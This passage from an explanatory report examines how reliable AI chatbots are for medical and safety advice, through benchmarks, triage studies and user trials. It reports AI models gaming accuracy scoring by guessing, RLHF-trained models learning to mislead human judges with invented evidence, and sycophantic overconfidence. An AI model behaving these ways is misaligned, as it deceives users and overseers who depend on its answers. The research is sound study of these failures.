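The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out. The study was also a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

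These limits may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The system also did better on the more ordinary emergency cases, where a generalist is a fairer comparison. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study, published earlier in 2026, in which an OpenAI model was right or close to right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. Rock-Torcivia's *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (2026) identifies the model as o1. It was already old by then.

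MAI-DxO's success is compatible with ChatGPT Health's failures, partly because naming an illness is a different task from deciding what to do about it. ChatGPT Health recognised ketoacidosis and still got the urgency wrong. MAI-DxO also used a panel of agents running on some of the strongest models available, while ChatGPT Health was a consumer product that apparently used a small model. In Microsoft's simulation, MAI-DxO could request an examination or a blood test and get the result. A person at home with stomach pain may not know which details matter and can't order a scan.

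An 83% score also means that the system missed about 52 of the 304 hard cases. It would be an excellent second opinion for a patient whose alternative is a generalist with a 36% chance of being right. But if the treatment wasn't working, the patient would have good reason to keep looking for another diagnosis.

### Why an average hides the worst errors

An overall accuracy score can hide errors in emergencies. In the triage reply's comparison of four formats, switching from the original prompt to one in a patient's voice with a free answer lowered accuracy across the 60 vignettes by only 3 percentage points, but tripled measured under-triage in the emergency vignettes. Only four of the 60 vignettes were emergencies, so even a large change in their results has little effect on the average.

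ChatGPT Health's errors were just as unevenly spread. It under-triaged in 43 of its responses to the clear-cut cases (9%), and 28 of those 43 concerned asthma. In several other fields, including heart and skin problems, it under-triaged none of the clear-cut cases. The risk of under-triage would therefore be far above 9% for a user who was wheezing and far below it for one with a changing mole.

Researchers can reduce this problem by giving dangerous mistakes more weight. In NOHARM's overall score, a severe error counts three times as much as a moderate one and 24 times as much as a mild one. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of the models stable, not to estimate how much worse a severe injury is. Readers also can't tell from a single score whether a model makes many mild errors or a few severe ones, so the separate figure for severe harm is more useful to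 someone deciding whether to rely on the advice.

These percentages can't be applied to wiring or tides. A medical question often has several acceptable answers, while a tide time is either right or wrong for a particular place and date. The same AI tool can also be good at one part of a job and bad at the next. The boat owner, for example, got sound advice about currents along with a route that crossed the island of Manhattan. Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues looked at hazards outside the clinic, but their method could show only what kinds of mistakes occur, not how often. Measuring an error rate for household electrics would require questions on that subject and electricians to grade the answers.

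A test of ordinary size will also usually miss very rare errors. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, a test with 100 unrelated questions has about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous answers. Even a perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with a true error rate of around 3%. Asking about the same illness 16 times with small changes to the patient helps to show whether the answers are consistent, but it provides little information about illnesses left out of the test. The 128 correct responses on obvious emergencies, for example, cover only four illnesses.

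With enough users, errors too rare for a test to catch can still affect many people. If one in a hundred of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week asked about something urgent, and one in a thousand of those answers were dangerously wrong, 3,000 people would receive a dangerous answer every week. Both proportions are invented. A model that gave dangerous answers this rarely would look almost perfect on any of the tests above.

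## Why does a wrong answer read like a right one?

People who are out of their depth usually show it by hesitating, misusing technical terms or saying they would have to look something up. A chatbot's wrong answers often contain no such signs, largely because of how developers train and test LLMs.

### Training on likely text

In pretraining, the first stage of their training, LLMs learn to predict the next word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why this teaches style better than facts in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Spelling, grammar and politeness follow patterns that recur in almost every document, so the model gets a lot of practice at them. A one-off fact, such as the birthday of someone mentioned only in an obituary, follows no such pattern. The model can still write a fluent sentence like "she was born on 14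 March", because its training text contained thousands of similar sentences about other people.

Their proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and call a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then, roughly:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The full version subtracts two corrections, which are small when there are far more possible wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities match its training text well. If somebody's birthday never appeared in that text, the model can't distinguish true dates from false ones, so it misclassifies about half of them. Doubling this gives an error rate close to 100% for the dates it writes, which makes sense because a random date is right only one time in 365. This can happen even if the training text contains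 no mistakes.

A related result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those facts appear many times in the training text.

The time of low water at one Welsh island on one October morning probably appears rarely in training data, like an obscure person's birthday and unlike the name of a capital city. A chatbot can look the time up, but if it answers from pretraining alone, a wrong time such as "9:30 am" fits the sentence as well as the correct one.

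The proof covers only pretraining. A simple program that gave answers from a checked list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors of this kind. Developers could in principle train a model to behave more like that program, and later stages of training do remove many errors. But the way developers usually score their models gives them a reason not to remove the rest.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

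Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score is:

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

saying "I don't know": 0

If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, answering gives a higher expected score whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with its 1-in-365 chance, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If each wrong answer instead loses L points, the expected score for answering is p − L × (1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

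Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions, and each has reliable answers to 60 of them. The first guesses at the remaining 40 and gets 10 right, while the second answers "I don't know" to those 40.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
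| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the guessing model wins by 10 points, although it gives 30 wrong answers and the cautious one gives none. Similarly, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

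A sensible penalty for wrong answers to safety-critical questions would be large. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They also tested whether models adjust to a stated penalty, by putting 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule written into each question. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. When the rule was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for an error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

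SimpleQA consists of obscure trivia, so these results don't give an error rate for questions about medicines or wiring. The arithmetic proves that an incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing comes from developers chasing benchmark scores.

### Training on human approval

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the LLM to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Among other benefits, RLHF has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

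People who rate an LLM's answers during training can reward only the qualities they notice. They often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to research cited in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). If the model trained to predict their ratings learns that preference too, the LLM can raise its score by sounding sure. The effect should grow the more strongly training favors high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, treats this pressure as a setting that developers can turn up. Generating many answers and showing the user only the top-scoring one applies the same kind of pressure.

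In the best-known experiment on the problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. The training barely changed how often the model was right, but the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained model had picked out misleading quotations, invented evidence and built arguments that were consistent but untrue. For a version trained on more general preferences, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%.

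*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the original paper's training code. The code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of examples. The second model, which scored the answers, never saw the stories. This setup couldn't reward answers for being true, so it could reward little except persuasive argument.

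Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when the general version was rerun with full stories, a newer model and room for the model to reason before answering. With the stories shortened again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. The rerun did not repeat the part with human judges.

Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that real raters often have no time to check long sources either. That is a fair point about lay users, who can't check an answer about wiring before they give it a thumbs-up, but the jump from 41% to 65% is still poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial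 systems trained on their users' reactions.

### Calibration and discrimination

If a chatbot sounded less sure whenever it was wrong, users could treat its tone as a warning. Whether tone can serve this purpose depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely the chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is whether its confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

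Someone deciding whether to believe one particular answer needs discrimination more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on wet days and dry ones. Nobody could use it to decide when to take an umbrella. A forecaster who announces 99% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one is badly calibrated, but anyone who spotted the pattern would know when to take one.

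Reinforcement learning can worsen a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Users see only the text of an answer, not these probabilities.

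Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked chatbots to rate their own confidence. They used GPT-5.4 to write 112 psychiatric cases in 28 sets of four, one for each level of urgency from routine care to an immediate emergency. A psychiatrist screened all the cases, and 50 clinicians independently rated their urgency. Another LLM turned each case into a message of about 560 words from the patient or someone close to them. Each of the 15 chatbots then had to choose a level of urgency, explain the choice and rate its confidence.

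The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and in each of those 23 they still recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few failures (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Among cases that at least three quarters of the clinicians had called emergencies, the rate was 8.1%. Of the chatbots' 786 wrong choices, 763 were too urgent.

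The chatbots' confidence ratings did not distinguish the dangerous answers from the rest. Of the 1,665 ratings available, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. About 22 of those 23 would be expected to be high even if confidence had no connection with missing an emergency, and 23 cases are too few to show that chatbots are especially confident when they miss one.

The chatbots were right about 94% of emergencies, so a "high" confidence rating was reasonable on average for a person in a crisis, but it didn't help identify the 6% they got wrong. Calibration was much worse across all four levels of urgency, where the chatbots chose the intended level only 53% of the time. Some of those cases were matters of opinion, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time on average.

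The explanations didn't expose the errors either. In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating severely or could no longer stay safe, but then gave the absence of suicidal intent or current violence as a reason for less urgency. A worried relative would find most of the alarming facts in the answer, along with a plausible reason to wait until tomorrow.

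### What readers take for accuracy

A detailed explanation helps someone who knows the subject check an answer, but it may mainly make everyone else more confident in it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely an LLM's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

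Ease of reading has a similar effect. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were more likely to call a statement true when it was easy to read. Relying on this feeling makes some sense in ordinary life, because familiar statements are easier to take in and are often true. Clear writing also used to take effort, so a careful explanation was some evidence of a careful author, but an LLM writes just as smoothly about invented facts as about real ones.

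People seem to rely more on how an answer reads when it is harder to check. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people judged answers from several LLMs over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass. They also mixed up criteria they were supposed to rate separately, such as correctness and relevance. The tasks and rating forms changed between rounds, so the study can't isolate the cause. Someone with a leaking pipe mostly wants to get on with the repair, and so may check an answer less carefully than these participants, who were trying to find faults.

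Consumer products can add to the effect. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the programming interface. The ChatGPT answers were also easier to read and had more headings, lists and emojis. GPT-5.4's answers were also longer in ChatGPT, but they were harder to read and had less formatting than those from the programming interface.

### The warning that isn't there

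Omissions are the hardest faults to notice, because every sentence in the answer may be true. Suppose someone asks how to clean a toilet with bleach, and the answer explains the dilution, the gloves and the waiting time but doesn't mention that bleach gives off a poisonous gas when mixed with an acidic descaler. The reader could check every instruction against the label and find no mistake. Only someone who already knew about the danger would notice that the warning was missing. A long answer makes the omission even harder to notice because it looks thorough. In the NOHARM tests, most of the severe errors were omissions.

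Sometimes a model can give the needed caution but omits it because of how the user asked. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. When the models were asked for an academic assessment, 92–100% of their answers included the caution that the evidence was too weak. When they were asked for practical advice about the same data, only 7–18% did. Of 200 answers to requests for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one included it.

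A single follow-up message asking the model to reconsider the judgment from the perspective of causal relationships restored the caution in 71–100% of cases, so the models were evidently able to produce it. But a user has to suspect that something is missing before asking for it, and lay users in a hurry usually ask the practical question. The scenarios were all about companies adopting AI, so the percentages may differ for questions about medicines or ladders. Still, safety questions typically take the form "what should I do?", and in this experiment the models dropped the caveats when asked that kind of question.

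### Answers the user never compares

An LLM usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a popular chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong. Seeing three conflicting answers would alert a user that something was wrong, but a user who asks only once sees a single specific answer.

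Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question can reveal errors quite well. In one of their SimpleQA experiments, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. An ordinary chatbot gives its user only one answer, so the user can't see such disagreement.

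How much the answers vary depends on what the researchers compare. Pu and colleagues asked the same system each of 50 health questions three times. On average, two GPT-5.4 answers to the same question shared only 17–18% of all the web pages that either one cited. The overlap was about 62% for clinical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the same messages in the psychiatric study, the recommended urgency hardly changed. Having a different LLM rewrite the messages changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

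But averages can hide a borderline case. If 25 patients had each asked GPT-5.2 once about the asthma attack in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' forced-letter test, 21 would have received less urgent advice, without knowing that the other four had been told to go to the emergency department immediately. The wording of a question can also affect the quality of the answer (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*), and users don't know which wording works best.

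Asking twice does not protect against an error the model makes every time. The stable results in the psychiatric study suggest that the chatbots would have missed most of the same emergencies if asked again.

### Fewer disclaimers

Chatbots' medical answers now rarely include a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from several years 500 medical questions and checked the answers for disclaimers. The share with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to about 1% for those from 2025. For answers about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

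In April 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant was the default model for all ChatGPT account holders, and Pu and colleagues found self-limiting phrases such as "I cannot" in 6% of its replies in the chatbot. In ChatGPT Health, which they tested in August with the same model, the rate was under 1%. For GPT-5.4, which only paying subscribers could use, it was about 25%. These phrases are narrower than the disclaimers in the earlier study, so the figures don't show whether its trend continued, but they do show that the rate can vary widely with the model and the product.

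The loss of disclaimers may matter less than it sounds. A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help users work out which answers to doubt. Even at the 2022 rate of 26%, disclaimers would have helped users identify errors only if they had appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A standard reminder to see a doctor might still prompt some people to check, if they read it.

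### What newer models have improved

Newer models have made the most progress on errors that come from missing knowledge or weak reasoning. Many can search the web for a one-off fact instead of producing a plausible one. Some mistakes have disappeared because models now work through a problem before answering. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. Kalai and colleagues report that models invent facts substantially less often than the early models did.

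Developers have only partly reduced guessing. GPT-5-mini's willingness to decline questions shows that models can be trained to do so, but the four leading models of late 2025 still answered far too often when errors had serious consequences. Web search won't remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no findable answer and a benchmark that counts only right answers will still favour a guess. It is hard to tell from outside how far developers have reduced the influence of human approval on models' answers, since the best-known experiment used a small, old model and a faulty setup.

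There is little sign that the remaining errors have become easier to see. All but one of the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study came out between March 2025 and March 2026, and nearly all their confidence ratings were high. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in four product families. The newer model recognised a larger share of emergencies in two families (by 7.1 and 4.2 percentage points), the same share in a third and a smaller share in the fourth (by 3.6 points). Two of Okumura's four models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were newer than all 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study, and they too dropped most of their caveats when asked for practical advice.

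## Do members of the public decide better with a chatbot?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to describe it, make sense of the reply and choose what to do. In most tests, researchers give the model a complete case and grade its reply, which leaves out the user's part. Fraile Navarro and colleagues criticized the ChatGPT Health test for this omission. To find out whether chatbots improve decisions, researchers have to compare members of the public who use one with others who use something else.

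### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford study of 1,298 British adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. One scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted (University of Oxford, 2026). The underlying illnesses ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

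They then answered two questions. The first asked which health service they needed, with five options from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The second asked them to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. An answer to the second question counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions.

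The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in it used a search engine or went to a website they trusted, usually that of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Each group produced 600 answers.

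When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group did significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of naming one 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

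The control group did not differ significantly from any of the chatbot groups in its choice of service. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the patient needed.

Choosing the right service matters more for safety than identifying the condition, because someone can call an ambulance for a brain haemorrhage without knowing that it is one. The chatbots did not measurably improve or worsen that choice, but with 600 answers in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of about five percentage points.

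### Where the information was lost

The models almost always identified a relevant condition, but their users usually did not. The conversations show how this happened, and the table gives the share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talks with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
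| Participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate of identifying a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points between the scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. So the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

Some of the earlier loss began with participants' incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The participants were working from a written account of the illness, which a real patient does not have.

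The models also made mistakes. Two of them focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two others gave correct answers at first but added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two participants sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood leaks into the space around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

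Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model's answers. In *Medical chatbots*, Lumley (2026) points out that one participant stressed that the headache had come on suddenly, while the other didn't mention it. Sudden onset is a warning sign of a haemorrhage, but a lay user may not know to mention it. Lumley, a biostatistician, argues that this doesn't excuse the chatbot, because learning what to ask is an important part of a doctor's training. If the chatbot had asked how the headache started, its advice might have been different. Instead, the participant received an answer that made sense for an ordinary headache, and had little reason to doubt it.

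The later loss happened when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have made about 34% of the listed conditions correct, so participants' judgement raised that share by less than five percentage points.

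These averages also allow a rough estimate of how well people filtered the chatbot's suggestions. If every condition they listed had come from the chatbot, they would have dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 32% of the right ones. The 44% only approximates how often people detected a wrong suggestion, because some participants had ideas of their own and people can leave out a condition without noticing that it is wrong. Still, the two figures suggest that people discarded right suggestions nearly as readily as wrong ones.

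Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply. Two seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it, and a few steered the conversation away from a mistake.

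Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The scripted conversations that Fraile Navarro and colleagues want would improve on single questions, but they might also make chatbots look safer than they are.

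### Old models and imagined illnesses

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that this would automatically help users. Their doubt seems reasonable for naming conditions, because the models alone already succeeded 95% of the time and more medical knowledge could add little. There was more room to improve on the choice of service. The models alone were wrong about this in nearly half of cases, so even a participant who followed the chatbot perfectly would often have chosen the wrong one.

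A newer chatbot might also ask better questions, or make clearer which of its suggestions was urgent. Either change would address a loss the trial found, but the 2024 results can't show how much of that loss remains.

The participants were also healthy people earning £2.25 for imagining an illness. Someone who is really ill can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they have to notice their own symptoms instead of reading about them. It isn't clear which effects would be larger. Basu (2026) notes that most clinical evaluations of LLMs use simulated settings and that evidence from live care is scarce.

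Another objection is that the trial shows less about misplaced trust than headlines about it suggested. Many participants saw a relevant condition in the chat but left it out of their answer, which is closer to ignoring good advice than to automation bias. The trial therefore offers some evidence that people have trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, but little that they believe chatbots too readily. Trouble judging suggestions would also make it hard for them to catch a dangerous error.

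### Rating answers without a conversation

Researchers can separate trust from communication by showing people finished answers and asking what they think of them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in *NEJM AI*. They took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors graded GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

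The study recruited 300 members of the public, 100 for each of three experiments. In one, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share rated valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
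| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Tendency to follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The AI's small lead on each measure was not statistically significant. Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers as invalid, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. They may have noticed some difference in quality, but they still accepted most of the low-accuracy answers.

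"Low accuracy" did not always mean wrong, however, because an answer could get that label if three of the four doctors marked it "maybe". The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have made them harsher. When six other doctors graded the AI's and the HealthTap doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been about as good as the HealthTap doctors' answers.

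The doctors' answers were also easy to beat on style. They were brief website replies, some of them hard to follow, and one, about taping an athlete's fingers, was full of typing errors. Participants said they understood the doctors' answers less well than the AI's, so they may have given them lower ratings because of the writing rather than the medical content. A doctor explaining the same thing in person might have scored much higher.

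GPT-3 dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. A current model would give far fewer answers that doctors rate as inaccurate, but the study can't show whether people would be better at noticing those that remain. The participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions and were not ill themselves. The ratings are reasonable evidence that lay users have trouble judging a short medical answer by reading it, but they don't show how many people would act on a dangerous one.

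### When the chatbot leads the interview

If people leave out important symptoms because they don't know which ones matter, a chatbot could help by asking. Google researchers tested this idea in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), using a chatbot built on Google's Gemini and offered through the Fitbit health app from June 2025 to April 2026. The 13,917 participants described their own symptoms to one of five versions of the chatbot, chosen at random.

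One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions. Two of these used the standard questions doctors learn for taking a medical history, and two let the model choose its own. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it appeared among the chatbot's five most likely explanations.

Each of the four versions that asked questions was more accurate than the one that let the user lead, by 27.57% on average. The versions with standard questions were right 78% of the time and those with the model's own questions 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The versions differed in their instructions, so a developer could apparently recover much of the missing information by changing the instructions, without building a more knowledgeable model.

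The researchers checked the diagnoses against those that participants said they had received from a healthcare provider. Doctors reviewed 517 of these cases in detail. Working from the same transcripts, the chatbot included the reported diagnosis in its top five more often than the doctors did, with odds 2.56 times as high. Its advantage was clearest in conversations where the doctors were not confident of their own diagnosis. However, the doctors were limited to the questions the chatbot had asked, whereas in a clinic they would have asked their own and examined the patient.

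This is strong evidence that a chatbot can do better when it takes a proper medical history, and it partly answers the objection that the illnesses in the Oxford trial were imaginary. But Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's conclusions, not the users' decisions. A user given five possible diagnoses still has to decide whether to go to hospital, and in the Oxford trial more information was lost after the chatbot made its suggestions than before.

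In a smaller study, one of Google's chatbots took medical histories from 98 real patients in a clinic while physicians watched every chat, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. That is encouraging, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The study ran at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company. People using the chatbot at home would also have no physician there to correct it.

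Some evidence about decisions is favourable too. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of both what patients intended to do and the care they actually sought. After using an AI symptom-assessment platform, patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. Actual use of care is a more relevant outcome than a score on an imagined case. However, the benefit may not extend to a general chatbot that relies on the user to volunteer information, because symptom checkers commonly take the user through a planned series of questions.

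People with some medical training can also gain a great deal from an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases of joint and immune-system disease. Those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the LLM users got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Putting a person between the model and the final answer therefore doesn't always lead to results as poor as the Oxford participants'. The students probably knew better than those participants which findings to report and what the suggested diagnoses meant.

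### Chatbot or search engine?

In a plain-language summary of the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots". In the trial, that was true for naming conditions, but the groups performed about equally at choosing a service. Rebecca Payne, a family doctor and the study's lead medical practitioner, told the University of Oxford that asking an LLM about symptoms can be dangerous. The trial supports this warning, but most answers in the control group were also wrong. On this evidence, someone who switched from a chatbot to a search engine would choose the right service about as often as before.

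The control group also had a good alternative in the NHS website, which is free, is written for the British public, and describes the services participants had to choose between. People who lack a comparable website or struggle to read one might gain more from a chatbot, but the trial can't show whether they would.

The comparison also depends on what people do with the information. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online. Nearly all used search engines for health information, and 63 used chatbots. About 19% of the chatbot users cross-checked the information, and 48% followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

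When people check advice less, they miss more errors, but fewer of those errors cause harm if fewer people follow the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot and a website leave their users with equally many undetected errors, but 48% of people act on the chatbot's advice and 60% on the website's. The chatbot would then lead to 20% fewer harmful actions. It would lose this advantage if its users missed 25% more errors. The survey measured neither errors nor harm, and 63 people are too few to settle the question, particularly now that chatbot use has grown so much.

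Search engines have also changed, and many now show an AI-written summary above the links, as Google began doing in France in July 2026. A control group allowed to search freely would now include many people reading AI advice. Researchers will have to decide whether future trials should compare chatbots with search as people now use it or with search without the AI summaries.

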